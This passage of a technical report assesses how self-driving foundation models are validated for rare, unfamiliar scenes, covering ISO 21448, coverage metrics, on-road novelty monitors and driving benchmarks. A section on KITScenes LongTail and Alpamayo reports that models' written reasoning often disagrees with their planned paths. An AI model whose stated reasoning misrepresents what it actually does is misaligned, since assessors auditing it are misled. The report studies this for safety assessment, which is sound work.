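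Without such an argument, the developer can try to compare how often each scenario occurs in the two cities. If no scenario is more than three times as common in the new city as in the old one, and the car handles each scenario the same way in both, the risk per mile is at most three times what it was. This method can't limit the risk from scenarios that never occurred in the old city, because any multiple of zero is still zero. Koopman's *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020) describes a test vehicle that went to Australia and encountered kangaroos. Its software estimated an animal's distance by assuming that the animal's feet were on the ground, which is often false for a hopping kangaroo. Driving more miles in a place without kangaroos would not have revealed the fault.

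## Scenario coverage and the detection of unfamiliar situations

In scenario-based testing, engineers list the situations a vehicle should handle, build tests for each and record which ones it passes. For example, a developer that plans to operate in Australia can test how its vehicle responds to a kangaroo without waiting for a test car to meet one on the road. This method lets engineers concentrate on rare and dangerous events, but it doesn't test the situations missing from the list, which make up Area 3.

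Before release, engineers use coverage metrics to estimate how much of the range of possible scenarios their tests have covered. On the road, a monitor can check whether the current scene looks unfamiliar, so that the car can slow down, stop or call a remote human for help.

### What ISO 21448 asks for

The standard covers unknown scenarios in a separate clause. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on hazard analysis for AI-based driving, outlines the order of work. Developers first identify hazards and set acceptance criteria (clause 6), then look for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions (clause 7) and change the design where the risk is too high (clause 8). They then plan their tests (clause 9), test the known hazardous scenarios (clause 10), and search for unknown ones (clause 11).

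Clause 11 takes up about two of the standard's roughly 180 pages. ISO lists its work products as validation results for unknown hazardous scenarios and an evaluation of the residual risk from those scenarios. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the results must show that this risk meets the acceptance criteria. Under the standard, developers evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and are expected to use statistical testing for unknown ones, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains.

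The standard sets no numerical limits. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, notes that the standard instead offers 16 methods for evaluating residual risk. ASAM observed that the draft standard gave no details on how to combine simulation with test tracks and real driving. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) lists the way acceptance criteria are specified as one of the standard's main problems, and everything in clause 11 depends on those criteria.

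Developers often make an overall criterion testable by dividing it among classes of scenario. Each class gets its own validation target, with a required coverage level and a confidence bound, as *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes. A class that nobody has thought of gets no target, so developers also need reason to believe that the list of classes is nearly complete.

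### What a coverage figure measures

Several coverage metrics come from the Dutch research organization TNO, where de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, distinguish a scenario from a scenario category. "Another vehicle cuts in" is a category, and one particular cut-in, with its own speeds and distances, is a scenario. Tags add details, such as a truck in the next lane. If N(L, C) is the number of recorded scenarios in category C with tag L, then

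coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

where the sum runs over every pairing of a tag with a category. The score reaches 100% when every pairing has at least n examples. Because each pairing counts only up to n, a hundred thousand ordinary scenarios can't make up for a missing rare one.

The researchers applied this formula to highD, which contains drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving at six places on German motorways. They used ten categories and 18 tags, and the least common of the 180 pairings had 12 examples, so coverage was 100% for n = 10. The tags describe the type, position, speed and manoeuvres of surrounding vehicles. None of them describes fire, so a burning car would probably count as a slower vehicle ahead, and the score would be 100% whether or not the data included one.

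A second group of metrics measures how much of the recordings the categories account for. The ten categories accounted for about 75% of the recorded time. In the rest, no surrounding vehicle was doing anything the ten categories describe, and adding an eleventh category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", raised the figure to 100%. (The ego vehicle is the one under study.) De Gelder's team points out that two categories, driving on a motorway and driving anywhere else, could also score 100% while missing important information. Software that detects scenarios that never happened could also produce a misleading score of 100%.

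For this reason, the team separates coverage from completeness. Completeness means that the driving data contain all the relevant details of the ODD, and that the scenarios describe all the relevant details in the data. Clause 11 needs something like completeness, but the paper leaves the metrics for it to future research.

*What Did I Learn?* (2025) proposes similar coverage for the data used to train a route planner. This would help show which situations are new to a model. Determining coverage is much harder for a foundation model, because someone would have to tag the vast general collection of images and text it was trained on as well as the driving data.

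Tagging driving data by hand takes 10 to 15 minutes per scene, according to *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), a study by Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro. The researchers fine-tuned a vision-language model to do the work. The model takes a few frames from a short scene and outputs yes or no for each of 68 types of traffic conflict, such as a vehicle turning across another's path. All 68 outputs matched the reference labels in 76.2% of 2,000 test scenes.

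The team then distilled this model into a much smaller one that uses the car's own sensor embeddings and takes about 7 seconds per scene instead of 69. Averaged over the groups of conflicts, about 18% of the conflicts the smaller model reports are absent from the reference labels, and it misses about 21% of those that are present. Most of the reference labels came from automated tools, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the model would agree with a careful human. Errors of this size hardly matter for common conflicts, but a few false reports of a rare conflict could make the tests appear to cover it when they don't.

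### Combinations outgrow tests

A category such as a cut-in still contains endless variation. Engineers describe it with parameters, including the speed of each vehicle, the gap between them and how sharply the other driver turns in. If engineers try five values for each of ten parameters, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. If each simulation takes ten seconds, running them all takes about 27,000 computer hours. This would cost about $44,000 at the cloud price of $1.624 an hour quoted in *Foundation Models for Rapid Autonomy Validation* (Farid, Schleede and colleagues, 2024).

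Adding five more parameters raises the number of combinations to 30.5 billion and the cost to about $138 million. These parameters could be rain, the angle of the sun, the road surface, the colour of the other vehicle and the distance to the nearest pedestrian. The cost covers one category and one version of the software.

Engineers can run fewer tests by covering combinations of only a few parameters at a time. About fifty carefully chosen tests can include every pair of values from the 15 parameters. But there are 56,875 possible combinations of three values, and each test contains 455 of them, so fifty tests cover at most 40%. They could easily miss a failure that occurs only when a low sun, a wet road and a white trailer are all present.

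Developers who simulate only a sample of the combinations need to know how many are enough. Amersbach and Winner (2019), in *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, estimated how many scenarios would match the evidence from the enormous distances that a purely statistical road test requires. Under their assumptions, about ten times as many were required as a developer could feasibly simulate. Cheaper computing may well have closed that gap since then, but it doesn't remove other obstacles they identified, including a shortage of representative scenario catalogues and of adequate sensor models.

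### Deciding that a catalogue is complete

A saturation curve plots the number of scenario types found against the distance driven. It rises quickly at first, then flattens as new types turn up less often. A team may take the flattening as a sign that it has found nearly every type.

Some companies rely on this kind of reasoning. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one practitioner at each of nine companies in six countries. Two described "data saturation", in which progress depends on collecting enough driving data and on the vehicle continuing to behave as expected as the miles accumulate. One of the two said it was hard to know how much road testing is enough. Others mentioned engineering experience, or limits of time and resources. None of the nine reported an established method for deciding when scenario coverage is sufficient. The sample is small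 and the researchers recruited most of it through their own contacts, but there is little reason to think this would make the companies look less methodical than they are.

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, base a statistical test on the flat part of the curve. They use the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many football stickers a collector has to buy, one at a time and at random, to complete the set. Each scenario type corresponds to a different sticker, and each recorded scenario corresponds to one purchase.

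The type that matters is one nobody has recorded, so the researchers add an imaginary type with an assumed frequency p and scale the others down to make room for it. A computer then draws scenarios at random until every type has appeared, and repeats this many times. The required sample size S is the number of draws that completes the set in, say, 95% of the runs. If the imaginary type is much rarer than all the others, waiting for it takes up nearly all the time, and

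S ≈ −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

This is the same formula as the one for failure-free miles. For a scenario type that makes up one in 1,000 scenarios, the formula gives 2,996 samples, and the team's simulations gave 2,991.

In the paper's worked example, a developer has recorded 50,000 motorway scenarios and sorted them into 45 types. At 99% confidence, ruling out another type that occurs once in 10,000 scenarios requires 46,561 samples, so the catalogue is complete down to that frequency. Ruling out a type that occurs once in 100,000 requires about half a million samples, so the developer has to keep collecting. As with failure-free miles, the 99% isn't the probability that no such type exists.

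One scenario in 10,000 is also not very rare. De Gelder's team found about 237,000 scenarios in highD, or roughly six per kilometre. At that density, a one-in-10,000 type comes up about once every thousand miles. A fleet would have to record 30 million miles to rule out, at 95% confidence, a type that comes up once every ten million miles.

The method assumes that samples are independent and come from the places where the car will drive. Hauer's team warns that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenarios that occur in mountains. The result also depends on how finely the developer divides scenarios into types, as a Good–Turing estimate does.

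For *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to sort 14,058 three-second scenes from highD, using a different number of categories each time. They calculated the sample size needed to rule out a new category with a frequency of one in 1,000.

| Categories | Samples needed at 95% confidence | Are 14,058 scenes enough? |
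|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | Yes |
| 128 | 29,986 | No |
| 253 | 35,773 | No |

The figures are approximate because the team ran fewer simulations than the method requires. The team also balanced the data so that staying in lane, changing to the left and changing to the right each made up about a third of the scenes, unlike real motorway driving. But the pattern is to be expected, since finer categories are rarer and take longer to complete.

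Roßberg's team says this contradicts Hauer's finding that the number of types makes no difference. The two findings can be reconciled because in both papers the rarest types determine how many samples are required, and dividing scenarios more finely creates rare types. Hauer's team also tried a distribution of 30 types, half of them very rare, and the number of samples required for the same new type rose from about 3,000 to about 46,000.

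A developer can therefore complete its catalogue sooner by defining types broadly, but many unfamiliar situations will then fall within a type already marked as covered. Roßberg's team warns that too few categories may group dissimilar scenes together, and reports no reliable way to choose the right number. Hauer's team leaves open how to decide whether a system has encountered enough variations of each type.

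### What a passed test says about its neighbours

Suppose that another vehicle cuts in 20 metres ahead of an automated car, which brakes and never gets closer than 4 metres. Engineers would like to know what happens when the gap is 18 metres. If they can show that each metre taken off the starting gap reduces the closest distance by at most half a metre, the car stays clear for every gap down to 12 metres. In general, a test with a safety margin m covers all variations within a distance

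r = m / L

where L is the most that the margin can change per unit of variation. When L is known and small, a limited number of tests can cover a continuous range. When nobody can put a limit on L, each test covers only itself.

Engineers can work out L for a simple braking rule from the reaction time and the physics of braking. They have no similarly simple method for a large neural network that reads camera images. Very small changes to an image can greatly change the network's output, and the limits mathematicians can prove for large networks are usually too loose to be useful.

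A driving system's decisions complicate scenario testing even when everything else varies smoothly. Hauer's team describes a test in which a car has to move into a gap between two others without getting too close to them. One version of the software changes lane and leaves too little room, so the test reveals a fault. Another version requires a larger safety distance and never changes lane, so the same test reveals nothing about its lane changes. Even within a single system, a small change in the scene can produce completely different behaviour near a point where the system switches from waiting to going. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt conclude that replaying recorded drives is generally equivalent to random testing, and that each new system needs new test cases.

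The case for foundation models implies that if a model represents scenes by what they mean, it should treat a burning van much like a burning car, and success with one should carry over to the other. A developer could test pairs of related scenes and report how often the vehicle fails the second after passing the first. It could also test variations drawn at random from within a category. After about 3,000 passes without a failure, it could say with 95% confidence that the vehicle fails fewer than one in 1,000 such variations. That figure would hold only for variations drawn in the same way, and the developer would need a separate figure for every category.

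Tests also have to use the version of the model that runs in the car. An engineer told Song and colleagues that models may behave differently after a team converts and compresses them to run on a vehicle's computer. Distilled models may also behave differently from the models they were distilled from.

### Using a foundation model to choose the tests

Zoox, which develops robotaxis, uses a foundation model to decide which recorded scenes are worth simulating again, not to drive its cars. Farid and colleagues trained the model, a masked autoencoder, on 14 million ten-second snippets of driving by hiding parts of each snippet and having the model fill them in. To do this well, the model has to learn how traffic usually behaves. It condenses each snippet into 64 numbers, and snippets with similar numbers tend to show similar situations. Among the groups of similar snippets the team examined,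 one contained unprotected left turns in which the car yielded to a pedestrian or cyclist, and another contained double-parked vehicles that the car steered around.

The team then added a small network that predicts how likely a scene is to end in a collision when Zoox simulates it again. They trained it on 80,000 snippets, half of which had ended in simulated collisions. The sampling method groups scenes by similarity and predicted difficulty, then chooses groups at random, favoring the difficult ones. A constant in the formula ensures that easy groups can still be chosen.

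The team simulated 800,000 scenes that the difficulty model had not been trained on, equal to about 50,000 miles of driving, and found 1,300 collisions. They could then check how many of those collisions each sampling method would have found with fewer simulations. A random tenth of the scenes would contain 130 on average. Taking the scenes with the highest difficulty scores found the most collisions for a given number of simulations, but it left out 8% of the groups. The combined method represented every group well but found fewer collisions than this.

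Thirteen hundred collisions in 50,000 miles is one every 38 miles, and Zoox's cars obviously don't crash that often. According to the paper, some collisions in the training data were false, for instance because the simulated drive had diverged from the recording. The count is useful for comparing two versions of the software, which is how the team intends to use it.

The method estimates the collision rate for all 800,000 scenes by assuming that the scenes sampled from each group are representative of that group. But the model learned to group scenes by reconstructing positions, speeds, sizes, object types, traffic signals and lanes, without using camera images. It would represent a burning car as a stationary vehicle of ordinary size, and would very probably group the scene with those in which the self-driving car steers around a double-parked vehicle.

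Suppose that group has 10,000 scenes, one of them with a fire, and the developer samples 500. The sample has a 95% chance of missing the fire, and if it does, the estimate for the group will look excellent. The difficulty score can't help much, because it uses the same inputs and was trained on the failures of earlier software. The model also averages the car's state over ten seconds, which may hide an event that lasts half a second.

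Adding camera images would help with fires, but it wouldn't remove the underlying problem. A representation is useful for grouping because it discards detail, and the training objective determines which details it keeps without accounting for crashes that the new software has yet to have. Engineers could check how serious this is by taking known failures, adding the harmless scenes that most resemble them, and seeing whether the model puts the two in different groups. Zoox's method has an advantage over choosing only difficult scenes because it keeps simulating kinds of driving that nobody expects to go wrong. According to the paper, however, it relies on a set of recordings that already covers the distribution of driving. It would have no group for kangaroos, for example, if no Zoox car had recorded one.

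### Noticing an unfamiliar scene on the road

A monitor in the car can raise an alarm when a camera image differs too much from what is familiar, so it needs a description of familiar scenes rather than a catalogue of dangers. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, British Machine Vision Conference, 2025) tested how well foundation models do this.

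The team used existing vision models, one at a time, to turn images into lists of numbers. They fitted a statistical model to the numbers from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, to score how typical any new image was. The familiar test images were Cityscapes scenes that they had held back. The unfamiliar ones showed real objects lying on the road, artificial objects edited into street scenes, or bad weather. Grounding DINO, a model trained on pictures together with text, gave the best results when combined with a statistical method called a normalizing flow.

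The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that each monitor missed when its threshold was set to give false alarms on 5% of familiar images. The second column is for a network with the same architecture but narrower training, on the ImageNet image collection. GradNorm is an older method that checks for unusual signals inside the perception network.

| Unfamiliar images | Grounding DINO | ImageNet network | GradNorm |
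|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects on the road | 16% | 44% | 43% |
| Objects edited into scenes | 2% | 53% | 94% |
| Dense artificial fog | 0% | 35% | 6% |
| Artificial rain | 2% | 5% | 0% |

The first two columns are good evidence that broad training helps a monitor recognize strange objects. Performance was worse when the change was subtle or natural. Grounding DINO missed 36% of the images with light artificial fog and 35% of those with real rain. Traces left by the editing may have helped it detect edited objects, which could partly explain why it did worse on real ones.

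The team also checked whether perception software makes more errors on images with low scores. They took networks trained on Cityscapes and had them label every part of each image in a set of street scenes from India. For one network, the overlap between its labels and the correct ones averaged 43.6% over all the images and 49.4% over the quarter that the monitor rated most familiar. The monitor's score is therefore somewhat related to errors, but discarding three-quarters of the images raised the average overlap by only about six percentage points.

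False alarms limit how a car can use such a monitor. If it makes one independent judgement per second and 5% of familiar scenes set it off, it raises three false alarms a minute. Reducing that to one an hour requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.03%, and a threshold that lenient will miss more unfamiliar scenes. The paper doesn't give miss rates at that setting. A real monitor could combine many frames before reacting, which should help, but successive frames are similar, so an object missed in one is likely to be missed in the next. A late detection may also leave too little room to stop.

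Keser's team defines "familiar" by the data used to train the perception system. This is easy when the data is a single set of street scenes, but harder when the driving model is a foundation model. If the monitor learns only from a developer's driving data, it will raise an alarm at burning cars and other rare scenes that the driving model may handle well because of its broader training. The car would then stop or call for help in the situations where generalization was supposed to let it carry on. If the monitor instead counts everything in the broader training data as familiar, it may accept a scene just because the internet contains many similar pictures, even if the model can't drive through it safely.

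### Familiar objects with an unfamiliar meaning

A stop sign pictured on a roadside billboard is much harder for this kind of monitor to flag than flames, which look unusual. Streets, billboards and stop signs all appear in ordinary driving data, so the image may get a typical score. Only the relation between them is unusual, because the sign is part of an advertisement and doesn't apply to the road. A car that misses this could brake hard in fast traffic.

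A monitor of visual rarity can also make the opposite mistake and flag a harmless scene, because it doesn't measure danger. A parade float may look unlike anything in the training data and require the car only to keep its distance. The test images in Keser's study contained new objects or new conditions, so the study's miss rates don't apply to familiar objects whose meaning has changed.

Language models are a good candidate for detecting unfamiliar situations because they have learned a lot about what objects are for and where they belong. The car could give one a description of the scene and prompt it to identify anything that should change how a driver responds. But if the perception system reports only "stop sign, 40 metres ahead", the language model has no information from which to detect anything unusual. A vision-language model avoids that problem by processing the image directly,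 but it may be too slow to help with sudden events, and it can miss anomalies or report ones that don't exist. Its developers would need to measure both kinds of error on scenes they had not used to write the model's instructions.

Whatever the monitor, its miss rate limits how much it can reduce residual risk. Let u be the rate of unfamiliar situations per mile, m the share that the monitor misses and q the chance that a missed one ends in a death. If the car's response to an alarm were perfectly safe, the remaining risk per mile would be

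u × m × q

In the Good–Turing example, a fleet that meets an unfamiliar type of situation once every 10,000 miles can match the American death rate only if no more than about one in 9,200 of these situations ends in a death. If a monitor misses 16% of them, the limit for the missed situations rises to about one in 1,500. The allowable death rate in situations the driving model must handle by generalizing would then be about six times higher, though still demanding to meet.

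The sixfold figure assumes that the situations the monitor misses are no more dangerous than the ones it catches, but they may well be. When the monitor fails to flag an unfamiliar scene, the driving model can also process it as ordinary and carry on as usual, particularly if both come from similar foundation models. If every fatal mistake happened in the 16% of situations that the monitor missed, the monitor would prevent no deaths. Stopping can also cause harm, such as a collision from behind, so the full calculation has to include the risk of stopping after both true and false alarms. To claim any reduction, a developer would have to measure how often the monitor raises an alarm in the scenes where the driving model fails.

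## Benchmark tests of foundation-model drivers on rare scenes

Researchers test how well foundation models drive in rare scenes with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of scenes scored by a common rule. Benchmarks provide the most direct evidence for the weakest version of the developers' claim, that these models do better on average in rare scenes than the systems they replace. A few benchmarks also test how well the models drive in cities they weren't trained on.

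### Rare scenes from German roads

Wagner, Taş and colleagues introduced the KITScenes LongTail benchmark in March 2026, in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, and updated its results in August. It contains 1,000 nine-second scenes recorded over two years, mostly around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. The team planned routes through construction zones and searched the recordings for accidents, road closures and bad weather. They also included night driving and overtaking at more than 100 km/h, because these are uncommon in nuScenes, a standard research dataset from Boston and Singapore. Some of the scenes, such as overtaking a truck at night, are therefore rare in datasets but common on German roads.

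A model receives camera images, the car's past path and an instruction such as "overtake car in front", and plans the next five seconds. The usual way to score a plan is to measure its distance from the path the human driver took, which penalizes a model for choosing a different but equally sensible manoeuvre. The multi-maneuver score instead compares the plan with three reference paths for each scene. A reference path is worth

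- 10 points if it is the expert driver's own path
- 7 if it is the same manoeuvre at the wrong speed
- 4 if it is reasonable but ignores the instruction
- 1 if it leaves the road without a crash
- 0 if it ends in a crash.

A plan gets a reference path's full points if it ends close enough to that path, and fewer if it ends further away. Jerky or winding plans lose up to two points. A smooth plan that resembles none of the references gets 3.5 points.

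The team tested seven driving models on 400 of the scenes, without training any of them on the dataset.

| Model | Writes or computes reasoning first | Mean score | Median score | Mean distance from the expert's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | No | 3.29 | 3.50 | 10.9 m |
| DMAD | No | 3.52 | 3.50 | 10.0 m |
| Epona | No | 2.74 | 2.50 | 17.7 m |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 3.13 | 2.50 | 22.1 m |
| OneVL | Yes | 3.91 | 3.50 | 3.7 m |
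| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes | 4.69 | 3.50 | 3.3 m |
| Alpamayo 2 | Yes | 5.06 | 3.50 | 2.5 m |

Wagner's team concludes that reasoning models generalize better to rare scenes. The mean scores of OneVL and the two Alpamayo models support this, but AutoVLA, which is also a reasoning model, scores below UniAD, a conventional end-to-end network.

Five of the seven models have a median of exactly 3.50, the score for a smooth plan that matches no reference path. Even Alpamayo 2 therefore probably matched none of the annotators' reference paths in a typical scene. Its higher mean would come from the scenes where it did well. For example, a model that matched the expert in 24% of scenes and matched no reference path in the rest would have a mean of 5.06 and a median of 3.50.

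The team takes an average score of around 4 to mean that the typical plan is safe but ignores the instruction. That seems generous, because the team also says that plans that match no reference can break traffic rules. Each scene has only three references, so a plan that hits something could score 3.5 if none of them shows that crash.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of broad training. UniAD was trained on nuScenes, which contains about five and a half hours of driving, while NVIDIA had tens of thousands of hours for Alpamayo, some of them from Europe. UniAD may have scored low partly because the roads and cameras in the test differed from those in its training data.

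Three general-purpose models provide a cleaner test because they had no driving-specific training. Given a single front-camera image, the past path and the instruction, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 4.18, GPT-5.6 Luna 4.05 and Claude Haiku 4.5 3.57. All three beat UniAD, so broad training seems to carry over to driving. But a smooth continuation of the past path earns 3.5 unless it resembles a crash, a departure from the road or an uncomfortable version of another reference, so scoring slightly above 3.5 is not much of an achievement.

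### Stated reasons and planned paths

Developers say that written reasoning lets a model handle scenes it has never encountered. If so, the planned path should follow from the reasoning. For example, if the reasoning reads "vehicle on fire ahead, slow down and stop," the path should not continue past the vehicle at full speed.

Wagner's team checked this by extracting the steering and acceleration actions in each piece of reasoning, for the first three seconds and for the last two. A small language model matched the wording to standard actions such as "decelerate slightly". The team then classified the planned path in the same terms and compared the two.

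All four stated actions matched the model's path in only 14% of scenes for Alpamayo 2 and 16% for Alpamayo 1.5. Among the ten models tested, the highest rate was 50%, for Cosmos-Reason2, and the lowest was 3%. Requiring all four to match is strict. Individually, 56% of Alpamayo 2's stated actions matched its path, and if matches were independent, all four would match in only about 10% of scenes. Some mismatches are also small, since at high speed a path that ends 20 centimetres to the left of straight ahead already counts as steering slightly left. But accepting the second-best interpretation of the wording raised Alpamayo 2's individual match rate only from 56% to 67%, so borderline wording doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

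The team compared each model's reasoning with its path by feeding the stated actions into a simple mathematical model of a car and scoring the resulting paths. Following the reasoning improved the scores of eight of the ten models. It lowered the mean scores of the other two, the Alpamayo models, by nearly 0.4 points, though they were the best planners in the study. When the reasoning and path disagreed and one scored higher, the reasoning scored higher 86% of the time for AutoVLA, but only 46% and 38% of the time for the Alpamayo models.

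The team also prevented the part of each model that produces the path from using the reasoning. Alpamayo 1.5's mean score rose from 4.69 to 4.81. Alpamayo 2's rose from 5.06 to 5.10, a difference well within the variation between runs. When the team raised a randomness setting until the reasoning became gibberish, both models still planned largely sensible paths. The path-producing part probably uses the camera images directly.

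So the text that Alpamayo writes as it drives does not explain why it is the best planner in this test. Reasoning could still have helped during training by teaching the network which parts of a scene matter. The team acknowledges that some reasoning may also take place inside the network without appearing as text.

Wagner's team argues that written reasoning is usually right, and is therefore a better basis for auditing these models than people assume. The exceptions matter more to a safety assessor, because a developer is most likely to deploy the best planner. Reading that the car noticed a fire and decided to stop tells an assessor little about where the car will go. The same caution applies to a challenge announced in NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, in which researchers compete to build models that reason in words about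 rare scenes.

### NVIDIA's own tests of Alpamayo

In *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA tested whether training with reasoning improves driving. Its researchers drew on 80,000 hours of driving from more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries and prepared 700,000 video clips with short explanations linking what the driver could see to what the driver did. They trained one version of the model on paths alone and another on paths with explanations, then tested both in regions excluded from training.

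On a set of difficult scenes, adding explanations reduced the error from 0.99 to 0.87 metres, or about 12%. On more ordinary scenes, the reduction was about 5%. This comparison is fairer than the one between Alpamayo and UniAD because the versions with and without explanations have the same design and were trained on the same driving data. However, the error measure is lenient, because the model outputs six paths and only the one closest to the human driver's path is scored, whereas a car has to choose one.

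The team also let the model drive in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's simulator, which reconstructs recorded drives and renders new camera views when the car leaves the original path. The test used 75 demanding 20-second scenarios.

| Result in AlpaSim | Trained on paths alone | Trained with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which the car left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Scenarios with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
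| Distance between events | 0.38 km ± 0.04 | 0.50 km ± 0.08 |
| Distance between events, without close encounters that weren't the car's fault | 0.86 km ± 0.11 | 0.87 km ± 0.18 |

NVIDIA describes the second row as a 25% reduction in close encounters, but across 75 scenarios that means about two encounters instead of three. The improvement in staying on the road is more convincing. The last row shows almost no change.

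Other vehicles and pedestrians followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. NVIDIA also excluded events in which the car strayed more than four metres from the recorded drive, to avoid errors caused by poor rendering. This exclusion makes the test unsuitable for scenes that call for a large detour, such as turning around to avoid a burning vehicle.

NVIDIA had already seen that a model's driving can fail to match its reasoning. When the researchers rewarded a small version of Alpamayo-R1 only for good reasoning, its reasoning score rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but agreement between reasoning and path fell from 62% to 53%. Adding a reward for agreement raised agreement to 85%. The much lower figures from Wagner's team could mean that this training carries over poorly to unfamiliar scenes, or that their measure is stricter. Applying one measure to both sets of scenes would show which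 explanation is correct.

The road test provides the least evidence. NVIDIA reports that a car running the model drove through complex urban traffic without human intervention, but does not say how far it drove. The example it gives is a stop at a red light followed by a turn.

### A small model ahead of a large one

In November, KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) described an open driving model that outperformed Alpamayo 1 (the public release of Alpamayo-R1) and Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim. The new model has 68 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns, while Alpamayo 1 has about 10 billion. It trained in less than a day on a single machine with eight processors, using about 1,800 hours of public driving data. Alpamayo 1 had about 44 times as much driving data.

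KE:SAI's explanation is that networks learn shortcuts in training. Most driving is uneventful, so a network can predict the next few seconds quite well by assuming that the car will keep its current speed. A network that learns this shortcut brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. Another shortcut is to steer towards the points that mark the planned route, which the network can do without using information about the road.

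To discourage both, KE:SAI first trained the network to perceive the scene without either cue. It then added the car's speed and, in the last stage, the route points, hiding each of them 91% of the time. Shortcuts that work in ordinary traffic can fail in rare scenes.

The ranking has limitations. The training data included about seven hours of AlpaSim's own training scenes, which may have made the simulator's images more familiar to the model. KE:SAI also doesn't claim to outperform Alpamayo 2 Super, which NVIDIA says has 34 billion parameters. Most importantly, AlpaSim mainly measures whether a car stays on the road and keeps clear of other traffic, which a model can do without understanding what flames mean.

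A small network without a language model can perform well in AlpaSim, so good performance there is weak evidence of broad knowledge. The result doesn't show whether broad knowledge helps in scenes where the right response depends on what an object means. Researchers could test this by running both models on two groups of rare scenes, one that mainly requires precise driving and one that requires understanding what objects mean.

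NVIDIA's own experiments suggest that scale helps, but with diminishing returns. Enlarging the language-model part of Alpamayo-R1 from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters reduced its error by 11%. Increasing the training data from 100,000 to 500,000 clips reduced the error by about 13%, but a further increase to 2 million clips reduced it by less than 1% more. The number of training steps stayed the same, which may have prevented the model from making full use of the extra clips. These figures are for general driving, so the returns could be larger for rare scenes.

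Comparisons between successive Alpamayo models don't isolate the effect of scale either. Alpamayo 2 Super is larger than its predecessors, but NVIDIA also gave it side and rear cameras. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* attributes specific improvements in version 1.5 to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards good behaviour.

### Transfer to new cities

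Variety in the data may matter more than quantity, according to the title of *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026). The study uses a model that learns to predict how a scene will develop and treats a large prediction error as a sign that the scene is complex. It trains the model on recordings from one group of cities and tests it, without further training, on recordings from different American cities. This tests whether the model can recognize difficult scenes in a new place, but not whether it can drive through them.

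In tests, driving software still performs worse in new cities. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) moved driving software from Singapore, where people drive on the left, to Boston and Pittsburgh. Software that practised for the new city, without any recordings of local drivers, did substantially better than software that was not adapted. *CityGen* (2026) introduces a benchmark with separate cities for training and testing, and reports that performance often drops severely in a new city. To reduce this drop, it generates training images in the style of the new city.

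The two results show that transfer to a new city can't be assumed, so a company should report its results in each new city both before and after any adaptation. They don't refute Wayve's claim to have driven in many cities without retraining, since Wayve's model had far more varied data.

### Waymo's collection of rare scenes

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset that Waymo built to test end-to-end models. It has 4,021 segments of real driving, and some cities appear only in the 1,505 test segments. Its scene categories include animals on the road, people directing traffic, flooded streets and roadside fires.

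The team used automatic rules to select 6,888 potentially unusual miles from logs covering 6.4 million miles. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. That is roughly one mile in every 3,100. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would cover about four such miles, so many drivers have met several of these scenes.

For each scene, trained raters chose three possible paths and scored them from 0 to 10, with at least one good path among them. If a model's plan lies within an allowed distance of a rated path, it gets that path's rating. Beyond that distance, the score is

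rating × 0.1^(d − 1)

where d is the plan's distance from the rated path divided by the allowed distance. A plan twice as far away as allowed therefore keeps only a tenth of the rating. The model gets its best score from the three paths, averaged over two moments in time, but never less than 4. A plan that turns right when all three raters' paths turn left still gets a 4.

Large models lead the public ranking, but not by much. Poutine, built on a vision-language model, scored 7.99. HMVLM and AutoVLA, built on models from the same family, scored 7.74 and 7.56. UniPlan, which has no language model, scored 7.78, and the lightweight Swin-Trajectory scored 7.54. Unlike AutoVLA's training, Poutine's also used the benchmark's own score as the reward.

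Xu's team suggests that language reasoning helps models learn from varied datasets, but its own comparison is mixed. AutoVLA, which trained on three datasets, did worse than HMVLM, which trained only on Waymo's. The models differ in too many ways to attribute the result to any single difference.

An average near 8 can also hide serious failures, which matter far more for safety than the average does. If a model got the minimum score in a tenth of the scenes and 8.43 in the others, its average would be 7.99, the same as Poutine's.

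*HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that uses this dataset, has a large vision-language model describe the hazards in each scene and suggest a response, which a smaller planner takes into account. The paper reports better results than earlier methods, but the large model had prepared all its descriptions in advance. A car on the road would have to wait for the descriptions or drive without them.

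### Noise, fog and stop signals

A driving model can also fail in a familiar situation when its cameras work poorly. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), both NVIDIA employees, tested this with Alpamayo R1 in *When and How Severely*. They altered the images in 1,996 driving clips in eight ways: random graininess at four strengths (10, 30, 50 and 70), darkening, brightening, and fog at two densities.

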